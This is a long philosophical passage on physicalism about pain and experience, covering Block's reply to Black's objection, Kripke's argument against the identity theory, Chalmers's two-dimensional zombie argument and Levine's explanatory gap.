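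- M is physical. White objects that no physical description is such that one could tell by reasoning alone that it stands for the same thing as "that feeling". He also argues that, if M were physical, I could believe that I had Q without believing that I was in a state with M. He thinks this is impossible, because there is no gap between having a feeling in mind and having in mind the way it presents itself.
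- M is non-physical. This is property dualism.
- M is topic-neutral, as Smart proposed. White takes a topic-neutral property to be a functional one, which consists in having certain causes and effects. He argues that M could be functional only if one could analyse the concept of pain a priori in terms of causes and effects, and that is deflationism.
- There is no M, because the concept refers to Q directly. On a view close to one that the philosopher Brian Loar once held, I have an ability to recognise Q, and my concept refers to whatever property triggers that ability. Block replies that a property could trigger a concept without any feeling being part of the concept, much as smoke sets off an alarm. The concept would not then be one by which I think of how the pain feels.

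If these objections all succeed, only dualism and deflationism remain.

The first objection depends on the regress being harmful, and some regresses are harmless. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that this is true, and so on for ever, but nobody has to finish the series to know what colour snow is. The regress about M looks worse because each step is supposed to explain something. We introduced M to explain how a rational person could doubt that Q is an oscillation. But a rational person could also doubt that M is B53, and the explanation of that doubt introduces another property. Block compares this to taking out a series of loans, each of which can be repaid only with the next. At every stage, the physicalist still has a mental property to account for.

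### Perry's answer

In *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*, Perry (2001) defended a version of the topic-neutral answer using Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about seeing red. She then leaves the room and sees something red for the first time.

While still in the room, Mary identifies a brain property that she calls "B52". After seeing red, she attends to her new experience and thinks, "This sensation is B52." This is news to her, and Perry agrees that it involves two modes of presentation: the scientific property of being B52 and the property of being the sensation that Mary is attending to. Perry argues that the concept of the second property leaves open whether the sensation is physical. If the sensation is B52, then B52 has the second property simply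 because of its relation to Mary, who is attending to it. Similarly, Venus is visible in the evening because of where it is in relation to people on Earth.

Block objects that Perry switches between the two kinds of mode. Black's question was about the property by which Mary thinks of her experience, but Perry answers it by arguing that her concept is neutral. Block's more serious objection concerns the words "sensation" and "attend". If we explain them in neutral terms, for instance as the effects of energy on the body and the processing of information, a zombie could have the concept too, so it would not be a concept by which anyone thinks of how red looks. We can also think of pain neutrally, as "whatever makes me buy aspirin", but this doesn't show that our ordinary way of thinking about how pain feels is neutral.

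Perry could reply that he is only explaining how Mary's thought comes to be about B52, not analysing experience, and that one can point at a thing without saying anything about its nature. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves out what changes when Mary sees red. She can now think about the state by having it. Saying that she attends to the state does not capture this change, because before she left the room she could have attended to it on a scan of someone else's brain and thought, "This state is B52."

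Perry also has a more general theory, on which a thought has "reflexive contents", which are truth conditions that mention the thinker or the thought itself. One such content of Mary's thought is that the sensation she is attending to has certain scientific properties. Mary need not have all the concepts used to state this content, as long as her reasoning is sensitive to it, or "attuned" to it, in Perry's term. Block finds this idea interesting but doubts that it helps here, because Mary does have a concept of how red looks, and the question is how that concept works.

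### A feeling that presents itself

Block's own answer starts with the idea that a feeling can represent itself in thought. A decorator might hold up a painted card and say, "I want the door this colour." The card shows which colour the decorator means because it has that colour itself. Block thinks something similar happens when I think that the pain I am having is the worst ever. My thought has the form "X is the worst ever", where X is the feeling itself. If I think about the pain the next day, a faint image of the feeling represents it instead.

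On this view the feeling is its own cognitive mode of presentation, because it is part of the thought. It is also its own metaphysical mode of presentation, because my thought picks out Q by means of Q itself, not some further property. So M = Q, and a physicalist who says that Q is an oscillation has also said what M is. No regress starts, because there is no second mental property to identify with something in the brain.

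This lets Block accept most of the options White had ruled out. M is mental, because it is a feeling, and it is physical if the feeling is physical. The idea that M does not exist is even partly true, since there is no M over and above Q.

Block argues that it can be news that Q is an oscillation, even if there is no further property on the mental side, because there is one on the scientific side. Neuroscientists pick out the oscillation by one of its effects, such as radiation that their instruments detect. One can rationally doubt whether the thing that affects the instruments is the thing that feels like this. So there are two metaphysical modes, the feeling itself and the property of affecting instruments in a certain way, and both can be physical. On Block's account, only the scientific mode of presenting pain is additional to the thing it presents, whereas being visible in the evening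 and being visible in the morning are both additional to being Venus.

Block has to revise his definition of a metaphysical mode to say this. He had defined it as a property of the concept's referent, and Q is not a property of Q, so he now allows the mode to be either a property of the referent or the referent itself. This seems fair, since the notion was meant to explain what connects a thought to its object, and a sample can connect them without a further property.

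A more serious difficulty is that one sample can stand for many things. The decorator's card might show scarlet, red in general, or a matt finish, and the decorator can say which is meant. When I have a cramp, I can use the feeling to think about the muscle in my leg or about the feeling itself. Block admits that he cannot say what makes the feeling stand for one and not the other, and thinks it is just a basic fact that experiences can work this way in thought. He also cannot say that the thinker determines which one it stands for by classifying the feeling, because he holds that in the simplest cases the sample works without any concept of it. The account therefore shows how a regress could be avoided, but does not fully explain how a feeling comes to refer to itself.

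People can also think about experiences that they are not having. Papineau revised his account to allow for this, so that using a phenomenal concept would not require having or imagining the experience. Block allows for concepts that only dispose a person to call up a sample of the experience, but treats them as derived from concepts that contain one. This is enough for his purpose, because the cases he has to explain are those where the feeling is present, which is when Black's objection is most forceful.

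Suppose a neuroscientist had a concept that picked out the oscillation directly, without relying on any further property, such as an effect. Both sides of the identity would then have the same metaphysical mode, and it would be harder to explain why nobody can know the identity a priori. Block replies that scientific concepts do not work like this. He may be right, but his reply depends heavily on how scientists happen to identify brain states. As Block himself says when criticising Perry, I could identify a brain state by its essential properties and still wonder whether it could occur without this feeling. That doubt would not be about whether the instruments were working.

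I think Block should explain that doubt by the two concepts alone. One contains a sample of the feeling and the other contains a description of neurons, and a thinker could not learn from either that they pick out the same thing. The Paderewski case suggests that this can be enough for rational doubt. If so, physicalists do not need to find a different property for each concept.

### "That very wet thing"

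Block uses the phrase "that very wet thing" to answer White's claim that M could not be physical because no physical description is a priori equivalent to "that feeling". Someone might say this of a wet dog. The phrase picks out the dog by its being covered with water, which is a physical property because being covered with water is being covered with H2O. But the speaker may never have heard of hydrogen or oxygen. A concept can therefore pick something out by a physical property even if the person using the concept doesn't know that the property is physical.

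The example depends on what makes a property physical. Block counts a property as physical if it can be expressed in the vocabulary of physical science. "My favourite property" might refer to being H2O, but that would not make being H2O a mental property, because referring to a property is different from expressing it. A property can also be expressible in physical terms even if a particular person does not know those terms.

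People sometimes make a similar mistake about cognitive modes. We can call a concept physical because it is a physical thing, as a sentence written in ink is, or because it uses the vocabulary of physics. White is right that no concept of how pain feels is physical in the second sense. But physicalists say that everything is physical, not that everyone thinks about everything in the language of physics.

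White also argued that I cannot believe that I have Q without believing that I am in a state with M. On Block's view, this is true when I think of both in terms of how they feel, because M is Q. I can still doubt that I am in a state with B53, even if B53 is M. This doubt doesn't show that there are two properties, just as the astronomer's ignorance doesn't show that there are two planets.

### Thick and thin properties

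White rejects the comparison with the wet dog because he holds that only a thin property can be a metaphysical mode of presentation. He calls a property thick if it has a hidden nature and thin if it does not. Being water is thick, because there is more to it than people can tell by looking and tasting. Mathematical and functional properties are thin. Modes of presentation are supposed to explain how a rational person sees things, and when a property is thick, only some aspect of it does that. Someone who knows that there is water in a glass but denies that there is H2O in it is thinking of the water as a clear, tasteless liquid. The hydrogen may be part of what makes the liquid clear, but it plays no part in how the person thinks of it.

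Block replies that an aspect of a property is just another property. He asks why, if properties can explain rational mistakes, the original property can't do so. He adds that thin properties have aspects too. For example, being caused by tacks is one aspect of the property of both being caused by tacks and causing people to say "ouch".

This does not quite answer White's point, since it seems right that hydrogen is no part of how the person thinks of water. Block's other reply is stronger. If M has to be thin, as White requires, then it must be either a functional property, which leads to deflationism, or a feeling with no hidden physical nature, which leads to dualism. Anyone who accepts the requirement has already given up the view that feelings are real, physical and not open to functional analysis. White needs to argue for the requirement, and the example of water gives him only limited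 support. It is not clear that one can separate a feeling from how it feels, as one can separate water from how it looks and tastes, so there may be no further thin property for White to find.

A dualist can accept that M has a hidden physical nature, as wetness does, and still make the objection. The dog's wetness also has an apparent side, which is how it looks and feels to people. If pain is similar, its hidden side is an oscillation and its apparent side is the feel. The dualist doesn't need to show that pain has no hidden side, because property dualism is true if the apparent side is a property distinct from everything physical.

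The physicalist should deny that the feel is a side of anything. On this view the feel is the oscillation, which people know both by having it and by studying it. It has a hidden nature only in the sense that people can have it without knowing what it is. This position is consistent, and the dualist cannot refute it just by repeating that the feel is apparent and the oscillation is not, because what is apparent to someone depends on how they are thinking of it.

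But the physicalist then has little to say about why this oscillation has a feel. Describing what the oscillation does in the brain leads back towards Smart's reply, and citing a further feature that makes it feel as it does introduces another property that needs explaining. Block's account shows that thinking of pain by its feel does not require a non-physical property, but it gives no reason to believe that the feel is an oscillation. That reason has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the argument about what pain causes.

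### Does every rational doubt need a possible world?

White argues for a second property in another way. In a chapter of Koons and Bealer's *The Waning of Materialism* (2010), he asks how someone could be fully rational in believing both "I am in pain" and "my C-fibres are not firing" if the pain is the firing of C-fibres. According to Hambly's *The Normative Property Dualism Argument*, White thinks we can explain this only by describing a possible world that fits how the person takes things to be.

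The familiar examples satisfy this demand. If someone denies that Hesperus is Phosphorus, we can describe a world in which the first body visible in the evening is not the last one visible in the morning. If someone denies that water is H2O, we can describe a world in which some other substance is colourless and tasteless and fills the lakes. In these worlds, the properties by which people identify the thing do not all belong to one thing. As Hambly points out, they are not worlds in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus or water is not H2O, since Kripke showed that there are none.

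If the same must hold for pain, the property by which people think of pain has to be able to occur without the property by which they think of C-fibres. Block can allow for this when the doubt is about instruments, because an instrument may give the wrong reading. But someone might trust the instruments and still think that the brain process could be present without the pain. If the pain is the brain process, no possible world fits what this person thinks.

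Block therefore rejects the demand. He grants that we can imagine pain without any brain process, or a brain process without pain, and that a rational person might believe either had happened. But a physicalist will say these situations are impossible, and people can rationally believe something impossible. A mathematician may have good evidence against a conjecture that later turns out to be a theorem, even though there is no possible world in which the theorem is false.

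White would say the mathematician's case is different, because one can prove the theorem a priori. He assumes that if no possible world fits a person's denial of an identity, one can establish the identity by reasoning alone. Hambly notes that White gives no argument for this assumption. Hambly still thinks the demand is provisionally reasonable, and challenges its opponents to explain rational disbelief without it.

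Hambly also applies the argument to ethics. Suppose that being what one ought to do is the same property as maximising happiness, and that people could discover this only a posteriori. A rational person could deny that they are the same, so by White's reasoning the property must have a further ethical property by which that person thinks of it. Philosophers who identify ethical properties with natural ones in this way therefore face much the same problem as physicalists about pain.

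Physicalists have good reason to resist White's demand until someone argues for it, because it rules out their position from the start. Block remarks that accepting it would lead straight to dualism by the route Kripke and Chalmers take, from what people can conceive to what is possible. Black's objection was supposed to be a separate argument for dualism, but it is no longer separate once this premise is added.

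## Can pain be separated from the feeling of pain?

Black's objection concerns a second property by which people think of pain, whereas Kripke's argument against the identity theory concerns what could have happened. Place and Smart thought that pain is a brain process but might have been something else. Kripke (1980) argued in *Naming and Necessity* that identity theorists cannot say this, because "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are rigid designators, like "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus".

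Many identity theorists thought the identity between a pain and a brain state was contingent. Benjamin Franklin was the inventor of bifocals, but he could have existed without inventing anything, so "the inventor of bifocals" is not rigid. In the same way, they thought, a brain state is a pain because of what usually causes it and what it makes people do, and the same state could have existed without those causes and effects. Kripke replied that the pain I have now could then have existed without being a pain, or even a mental state, which he found absurd.

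Identity theorists therefore have to deny that pain could occur without C-fibre firing, and explain why it seems to most people that it could.

### Heat and pain

Kripke thought that scientific identities allow such an explanation. People are inclined to say that heat might have turned out not to be the motion of molecules. If heat is the motion of molecules, that is impossible, but something else might have caused the sensation that heat causes in us, and creatures living with it might even have called it "heat". When we seem to imagine heat without moving molecules, we are imagining something else that feels like heat.

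The same explanation does not work for pain. Suppose we try to imagine something that merely feels like pain, in a creature without C-fibres. Anything that feels like pain is pain, so we have imagined pain without C-fibres after all. If we imagine C-fibres firing without anyone feeling pain, we have imagined C-fibre firing without pain. A sensation comes between heat and the person who detects it, but nothing comes between a pain and the person who has it. The argument is then:

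1. If pain is C-fibre firing, neither could occur without the other.
2. It seems that each could occur without the other.
3. If that impression is mistaken, there should be an explanation of why we have it.
4. The explanation that works for heat does not work for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain.
5. So, unless there is some other explanation, we should trust the impression and conclude that pain is not C-fibre firing.

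Kripke also made the point with a story about creation. To create heat, God only has to set molecules in motion. Creating beings who feel that motion as heat is a further task, which people confuse with making the motion into heat. But once God has created beings whose C-fibres fire, he still seems to have to make them feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle, as warmth or as nothing. If the firing were pain, this further step would be unnecessary.

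Replacing C-fibre firing with a functional state does not avoid the problem. Levine points to Block's example, in which the population of China is organised to satisfy a complete functional description of pain. It seems possible that the nation would feel nothing, so a functionalist has to explain away the same impression.

Kripke did not claim to have refuted every form of materialism. He said that the usual analogies fail, but that materialists might have another reply.

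### The other side of the identity

Kripke asked whether "pain" could have picked out something else. The philosopher Richard Boyd pointed out that the illusion that pain can occur without C-fibre firing might instead come from the term "C-fibre firing". If scientists identify C-fibre firing by its effects on instruments, as Block holds they do with his oscillation, someone who seems to imagine pain without the firing might really be imagining pain without those effects.

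This explains well the case where a patient is in agony and the scan shows nothing. It explains less well why zombies seem possible, because the description of a zombie specifies what every particle in its body is doing, not how the particles appear to an observer.

In *Mental Properties*, Bealer (1994) accepts Boyd's criticism of Kripke but thinks dualists have a better argument. That argument begins with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. Most people judge that this liquid is not water. This judgement conflicts with their feeling that water could have lacked hydrogen, so they have to explain one of them away.

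Bealer then imagines a planet where creatures behave exactly as we do when in pain, but where fibres made from other elements fire instead of C-fibres. It does not seem wrong to say that these creatures are in pain. Bealer concludes that we have no intuition about pain that conflicts with our impression that it could occur without C-fibres, so we should take that impression at face value.

Bealer is right that people don't think the chemistry of a creature's nerves settles whether it is in pain. But this counts mainly against identifying pain with C-fibre firing in particular. As Bealer grants, a physicalist could identify pain with some broader physical property that both kinds of fibre share. Bealer's example also suggests that we pick out pain by how it feels and not by a hidden structure, and many physicalists accept this.

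### Loar and the contingent mode of presentation

Brian Loar was one of them. He thought that arguments like Kripke's rely on an unstated principle about concepts. According to this principle, two conceptually independent concepts can pick out the same property only if at least one does so by a contingent feature of that property. *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* (Polcyn, 2007) examines the principle in detail.

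The concept of alcohol fits the principle. People think of alcohol as the ingredient that makes beer and wine intoxicating, whereas chemists think of it as CH3CH2OH. It is contingent that this compound intoxicates anyone, which explains why people had to discover that it was alcohol. But we think of pain by how it feels, which is essential to it, and Loar assumed that neuroscientific concepts also pick out brain states by what is essential to them. If so, the principle implies that the concept of pain and a neuroscientific concept can't pick out the same property.

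The principle is attractive because it seems that two concepts which both present a thing as it is in itself, and not through some accidental feature, should obviously present the same thing. Loar replied that this confuses concepts with properties. If one concept lets people recognise a state when they are in it, and another belongs to a scientific theory, the two may be independent because they play different roles in thought. We don't need a further property to explain their independence.

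Block also rejects the principle and offers a counterexample. George W. Bush developed from a sperm, which Block calls "Herbert", and an egg, which he calls "Barbara". The person formed from Herbert is the person formed from Barbara, and nobody could know this a priori. If Kripke is right that people could not have had different origins, coming from Herbert and coming from Barbara are both essential to Bush, so neither description picks him out by a contingent property.

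The example refutes the principle as Loar states it, but I doubt that it carries over to experience. Herbert might have fertilised a different egg, and then "the person formed from Herbert" would have picked out someone else. So a possible situation fits the doubt about whether the two descriptions apply to one person. Block admits "some contingency in the vicinity". A defender of Kripke can revise the principle to say that at least one concept must use a feature that its object could have lacked or that something else could have had. Coming from Herbert is a feature of the second kind, but feeling like pain is of neither kind, because every pain must feel that way and nothing else could.

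Coming from Herbert and coming from Barbara are also two properties. A property dualist could accept that a brain state has two essential properties, its electrical pattern and its feel. Physicalists need a single property that both concepts pick out directly, and Block's example does not provide one.

Polcyn argues that nobody has provided an example of properties that are identical a posteriori. When chemists discovered that water is H2O, they found that the same substance is clear and drinkable and is composed of H2O molecules, not that these properties are identical. Solidity does not provide an example either. A solid object tends to keep its shape because its molecules are fixed in place, and anyone who knows that the molecules are fixed can work out a priori that the object will keep its shape. Observation was needed to find out that the molecules in solid things are fixed. Polcyn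 concludes that we do not understand how properties could be identical a posteriori, as Loar's position requires them to be.

This shows that Loar cannot rely on the precedent of water, but not that his position is unintelligible. If we have a special way of thinking about our own experiences, we shouldn't expect to find an exact parallel elsewhere. Loar still has to explain how two concepts can pick out one property directly and yet be independent. Saying that they have different roles only begins to explain this, since, as Polcyn notes, concepts might have different roles because they pick things out by different properties.

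### Two kinds of imagination

Thomas Nagel suggested another source for the illusion in a footnote to "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), and Christopher Hill later developed the idea in defence of physicalism. Nagel distinguished two ways of imagining. To imagine something perceptually, we put ourselves in a state like the one we would be in if we perceived it. We imagine a brain this way when we picture grey tissue or a trace on a screen. To imagine something sympathetically, we put ourselves in a state that resembles the thing itself. This works only for mental states, as when we imagine a pain by calling up something a little like it.

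When we try to imagine a pain without its brain process, we imagine the pain sympathetically and the absence of the process perceptually. We can do both at once because the two acts of imagination are independent. To imagine a zombie, we picture the working brain without sympathetically imagining any experience. Nagel argued that we could do all this just as easily if the pain and the process were identical, so their connection would seem contingent even if it were necessary.

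A case Block mentions in another context makes this easier to believe. A person can have one concept of a shape from seeing it and another from touching it, and can reasonably apply one without the other. Picturing a round coin while imagining an empty hand does not show that visible roundness and tangible roundness are different properties.

Unlike Kripke's explanation of the illusion about heat, this one does not require anything that feels like pain without being pain, so it directly answers step 4 of his argument. It gives no reason to believe that pain is a brain process, since we could also imagine the two separately if they really were separate. But it makes the impression of contingency much weaker evidence for dualism.

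The account explains less about people who don't rely on images. Someone could read a complete description of a brain, picture nothing, and still find that the description did not imply that the brain's owner felt anything. Nagel's distinction between two kinds of imagination doesn't explain why the reader can't infer the feeling from the description. To explain that, a physicalist also needs an account of concepts.

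### Conceivable but impossible

Many physicalists think that zombies, like water without H2O, are conceivable but impossible. Papineau calls this the usual position among those who appeal to phenomenal concepts. Levine thought a materialist could "just stand pat" and say this, which is one reason he didn't think Kripke had refuted materialism.

Soames (2015), in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, argues that Kripke was wrong even about heat. On Kripke's account, we think of heat as whatever causes a certain sensation. Soames objects that we perceive heat itself, for instance by standing near a fire, and call that "heat". He compares this with the way he identifies his dog, Lilly. He can conceive of Lilly not being an animal, since he needed observation to find out that she is one. But he is then thinking about Lilly, not about a robot that looks like her. What he conceives is impossible because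 being an animal is essential to her.

On this view, the illusion of contingency arises because people assume that whatever they cannot rule out a priori could have been the case. They make the same mistake about Lilly, heat and pain, so the explanation applies to pain even though nothing could feel like pain without being pain. The difference Soames does see between heat and pain is that we perceive heat, whereas pain is itself a perception, normally of an injury.

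This seems a more natural description of how people think about heat than Kripke's. Still, whatever people have in mind, there could have been a robot that looked and behaved just like Lilly, and something other than molecular motion could have felt like heat. In each case, a possible world matches everything that the person imagining it could know a priori. But if physicalism is true, no possible world matches the description of a zombie in this way. Soames could reply, as Block does to White, that we don't need such a world to explain the illusion. Chalmers thinks its absence is a serious problem for physicalists.

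### Chalmers's two-dimensional argument

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers accepts that water without H2O is conceivable even though it is impossible, but argues that what we can conceive is still a guide to what is possible. He counts something as conceivable only if ideal a priori reasoning would not rule it out, so the denial of a provable theorem is not conceivable, even for someone who hasn't found the proof.

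Chalmers gives each term two intensions, which are rules that determine what the term picks out in each possible world. We find a term's primary intension by supposing that a given world is the actual one and asking what the term would then pick out. We find its secondary intension by holding fixed what the term picks out in the actual world and asking what it picks out in other possible worlds.

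| Term | Imagined world | Primary intension: what the term picks out if this world is our own | Secondary intension: what it picks out if this world is only a way things could have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water" | The lakes contain XYZ, and there is no H2O | XYZ | Nothing, because water is H2O |
| "pain" | Someone has a state that feels like pain, but no C-fibres fire | The state that feels like pain | The state that feels like pain |

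If chemists announced that our lakes had always contained XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ. Since our lakes in fact contain H2O, a world with XYZ in its lakes instead has no water. The two intensions of "water" differ because people identify water by its appearance, and other substances could have had that appearance. According to Chalmers, the two intensions of "pain" coincide because nothing could have the appearance of pain without being pain.

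The sentence "water is not H2O" is therefore true of the XYZ world on its primary intension and false on its secondary intension. Someone who conceives of water without H2O has a possible world in mind but describes it wrongly. Chalmers thinks every familiar example of an a posteriori necessity works like this, and proposes that whenever a sentence is conceivably true, its primary intension is true of some possible world.

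His argument against materialism applies this principle to zombies. Let P be a statement of all the truths of microphysics, and let Q be a truth about experience, for example that someone is conscious.

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, its primary intension is true of some possible world.
3. If its primary intension is true of some possible world, then either its secondary intension is also true of some possible world, or Russellian monism is true.
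4. If its secondary intension is true of some possible world, materialism is false.
5. So either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

If the primary and secondary intensions of both P and Q coincide, the world in step 2 is physically just like ours but has no consciousness. Chalmers thinks that Q's intensions coincide, for the reason given in the table. But P's may not, because "mass" may work like "water". It may pick out whatever property makes things resist acceleration and attract one another, and a different property could have done this. The zombies we conceive would then match us in the structure that physics describes, but not in the underlying nature of their matter.

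Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, believe that consciousness depends on this underlying nature. Chalmers allows that their view may count as physicalism, though many physicalists would reject it. Like Boyd, Russellian monists trace the illusion to the physical side of the identity, but their explanation adds something to physics as we know it.

Objections to the oddity of zombies do little to weaken the argument. Some philosophers doubt that zombies are coherent because, for example, zombies would talk at length about experiences they don't have. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only a much smaller difference to be conceivable, such as someone physically identical to me briefly seeing a slightly different shade in the background of their visual field.

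### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Some physicalists, such as Schroer, argue that the two intensions of phenomenal concepts, such as the concept of pain, may not coincide. Chalmers replies that if "pain" worked like "water", people would identify pain by some further property, and the argument would apply to that property. Pain might then be physical, but it would have a non-physical mode of presentation. This is Black's objection again, so a physicalist who wants to avoid it has good reason to agree with Chalmers that we pick out pain only by its feel.

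David Braddon-Mitchell, John Hawthorne and Robert Stalnaker independently suggested that the concept of consciousness is conditional: "consciousness" refers to a suitable non-physical property if our world contains one, and otherwise to a physical property. Since we can't know a priori that our world is wholly physical, we can't rule out a priori that zombies are possible. Chalmers objects that this explains only why it is conceivable that zombies are possible, whereas his premise is that zombies are conceivable. The objection seems right, because if the concept were conditional, anyone who assumed that our world is wholly physical could work out a priori that it contains no zombies. The suggestion therefore suits those who deny that zombies are conceivable better than it suits a posteriori physicalists.

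A posteriori physicalists accept step 1, so they have to reject step 2, which they often say assumes what they deny. Perry similarly objected that the zombie argument presupposes epiphenomenalism. Chalmers replied in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions* that the argument derives the possibility of zombies from two separate premises, that zombies are conceivable and that they are possible if conceivable. Many philosophers who reject epiphenomenalism accept one or the other.

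That reply shows that the argument isn't circular, but it doesn't give a physicalist a reason to accept step 2. Chalmers's main reason for the step is that it fits all the familiar cases, such as water, heat and Hesperus. A physicalist can answer that in those cases at least one of the concepts picks out its object by a contingent feature, which is why some possible world always fits what people conceive. If both concepts pick out pain directly, as Loar thought, there is no reason to expect such a world. The familiar cases therefore don't test step 2 in the kind of case in dispute.

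Physicalists who answer in this way have to accept a necessity unlike the others, one that even an ideal reasoner with a complete description of the physical world could not discover by reasoning. Chalmers calls this a "strong necessity" and doubts that there are any. I think the physicalist can reasonably accept one, but only with an explanation of why our concepts of experience should mislead us when others do not. Without that explanation, the exception looks as if it was made only to save the theory.

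### How philosophers divide

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report how academic philosophers answered a question about zombies in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. They invited 7,685 philosophers who worked in English-speaking countries or published in English, and 1,785 completed the survey. The figures below are for those who accepted or leaned towards each answer, and exclude anyone who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough to answer.

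| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zombies are inconceivable | 264 | 16.4% |
| Zombies are conceivable but not possible | 588 | 36.5% |
| Zombies are metaphysically possible | 393 | 24.4% |
| Other | 362 | 22.5% |

About three-fifths therefore thought that zombies are at least conceivable, and most of those thought that they are impossible. A posteriori physicalists defend this combination, and step 2 of Chalmers's argument rules it out. But some respondents may have used a weaker notion of conceivability than Chalmers does, and might expect further reasoning to expose a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

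In the same survey, 556 respondents favoured non-physicalism about the mind, so at least 163 of them did not say that zombies are possible. Some may have skipped the question, but others presumably reject physicalism for different reasons. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, so the percentages may not represent the profession exactly. They do show that some of Chalmers's critics reject his first premise, while a larger group appears to reject his second.

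## What would a true identity between pain and a brain state leave unexplained?

In 1983 Levine argued that even if pain is a brain state, such as the firing of C-fibres, we would not understand why that state feels as it does, and could not find out exactly which state it is. He started from Kripke's argument against the identity theory but drew only this conclusion, which he thought came closer than Kripke's own to what makes philosophers uneasy about materialism.

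### Role and feel

Levine traced the contrast between pain and heat to our concepts of them. Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever causes sensations of warmth, makes mercury expand in thermometers and makes some gases rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do all this. According to Levine, this causal role "exhausts our notion" of heat, so anyone who understands how molecules play the role has nothing more to understand.

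C-fibre firing could explain pain's causal role in the same way, but the concept of pain also includes how pain feels.

Levine's other example is colour vision. Let R be the full physical story of what happens when someone looks at a ripe McIntosh apple, and G the story for a ripe cucumber. The differences between R and G explain how people tell apples from cucumbers, but not why R goes with the experience people have of apples rather than the one they have of cucumbers. It seems just as easy to imagine the two experiences swapped. Levine found the same thought in John Locke, who held that God had attached sensations to the motions of particles and could have attached them differently.

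Kripke relied on the impression that C-fibres could fire without pain, and Levine used the explanatory gap to explain that impression. If nothing we know about C-fibres explains the feeling of pain, we can easily imagine them firing without it. Levine's argument does not depend on such a case being possible.

### Why not accept a brute fact?

Explanations have to stop somewhere. The laws of gravity explain why things fall, but Levine understood that physicists do not derive the gravitational constant, which fixes how strongly masses attract each other, from anything more basic. Nobody complains that this leaves a gap in the theory of falling bodies. A physicalist could say that the way C-fibre firing feels is another fact we do not derive from anything more basic.

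Levine admitted that he could not fully answer this without a theory of what makes something intelligible. His partial answer was that the gravitational constant belongs to fundamental physics, whereas experience occurs only in highly organised systems, and it would be odd if basic, unexplained facts first appeared at that level. He took materialism to imply that everything above the level of fundamental physics has a physical mechanism that makes it intelligible.

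A physicalist can reject that definition and say that materialism is about what exists, not what people can understand. But Smart objected to epiphenomenalism because it needs basic laws linking sensations to billions of neurons, and Levine complains that materialists still seem to need something similar. The materialists' best reply is that an identity does not link two things and so adds no basic law, though the identity may still need explaining.

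### A stricter test of explanation

Levine said in 1983 that an explanation must do more than let us deduce what it explains. Anyone can deduce that a patient is in pain from the premises that pain is C-fibre firing and that the patient's C-fibres are firing, but this deduction does not make the feeling any more intelligible. In 1993 he proposed a test: if certain facts explain a phenomenon, a person who understands the facts should be unable to conceive of them holding without the phenomenon.

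Levine's example was the boiling of water. Some fast-moving molecules near the surface escape the attraction of their neighbours, and the pressure they exert is called vapour pressure. Heating the water speeds up the molecules and raises this pressure. When it equals atmospheric pressure, large bubbles form in the water and burst at the surface. Levine claimed that someone who understood this explanation in enough detail could not conceive of H2O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level, provided the rest of chemistry stayed the same, though they could still conceive of some other liquid that behaved like water. With pain, we can conceive of either the feeling or the neural firing without the other.

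Levine described such explanations as having two stages. People first work out, more or less a priori, what causal role their concept of a thing involves, and scientists then discover what plays that role. To explain why water is colourless, for example, one first has to define colourlessness in terms of reflected light. The first stage can't be completed for the way pain feels, because describing pain's causes and effects seems to leave the feeling out.

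This account needs a theory of concepts, which Levine admitted he did not have. If all our beliefs about water's behaviour help to fix the concept, chemists changed the concept whenever they learned something new about water. If only some beliefs do, the theory has to specify which, and Levine doubted that anyone could do this. The boiling example is still convincing, because whether or not boiling is part of the concept of water, the molecular story explains why the liquid bubbles.

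### Why a difference in sense is not enough

A physicalist may say that the only reason we can't deduce the feeling from the firing is that "pain" and "C-fibre firing" differ in sense. Levine accepted that one state can have two modes of presentation. He suggested two properties, both harmless to physicalism, that could lead someone to mistake the one state for two: being what I am now consciously experiencing, and being the state that normally causes certain behaviour. This answers a dualist who infers that the feeling must be non-physical, but it does not explain the feeling.

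In the familiar cases, scientists also explain the features by which people first identified the thing:

| Identity | How people first identified the thing | What explains those features |
|---|---|---|
| Hesperus is Phosphorus | When and where it shines | The orbits of Venus and the Earth |
| Water is H2O | Its appearance, and when it freezes and boils | How H2O molecules move, attract one another and interact with light |
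| Pain is C-fibre firing | How it feels | Nothing yet known about C-fibres |

We seem to pick out the feeling of pain by the feeling itself, so the feature that presents pain to us is also what needs explaining. If the feeling were only an effect by which we detected pain, scientists could look for the mechanism that produced it, as they did with the boiling of water.

### What pain science explains

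In *Closing the Gap on Pain*, Polger and Sufka (2004) argue that neuroscientists can narrow the gap by describing pain in more detail. Pains differ in type, location, intensity, timing and unpleasantness, and researchers have matched many of these differences with parts of the nervous system.

Someone who stubs a toe feels a sharp pain in one spot, followed by a dull, spreading ache. A-delta fibres carry the signals for the sharp pain, and C-fibres carry the signals for the ache. A-delta fibres conduct faster because they are thicker and have an insulating sheath.

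Experimenters have also separated how intense a pain is from how unpleasant it is. In one study, volunteers put their hands in hot water while researchers used hypnotic suggestion to change the unpleasantness but not the intensity. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with how unpleasant the volunteers said the pain was. When researchers varied the intensity instead, the strongest change was in the primary somatosensory cortex, which contains a map of the body. A man whose stroke had damaged the hand region of that map felt no pain when a laser stimulated his left hand, even at three times the intensity that hurt his foot. But he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and wanted to avoid it.

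Polger and Sufka think that enough matches of this kind, together with a general theory of the nervous system, would justify identifying pains with brain processes, and that this would close the gap. They concede that no such theory exists yet, but regard this as ordinary unfinished science. Someone who accepted the atomic theory could be confident that uranium had an atomic number before knowing what it was.

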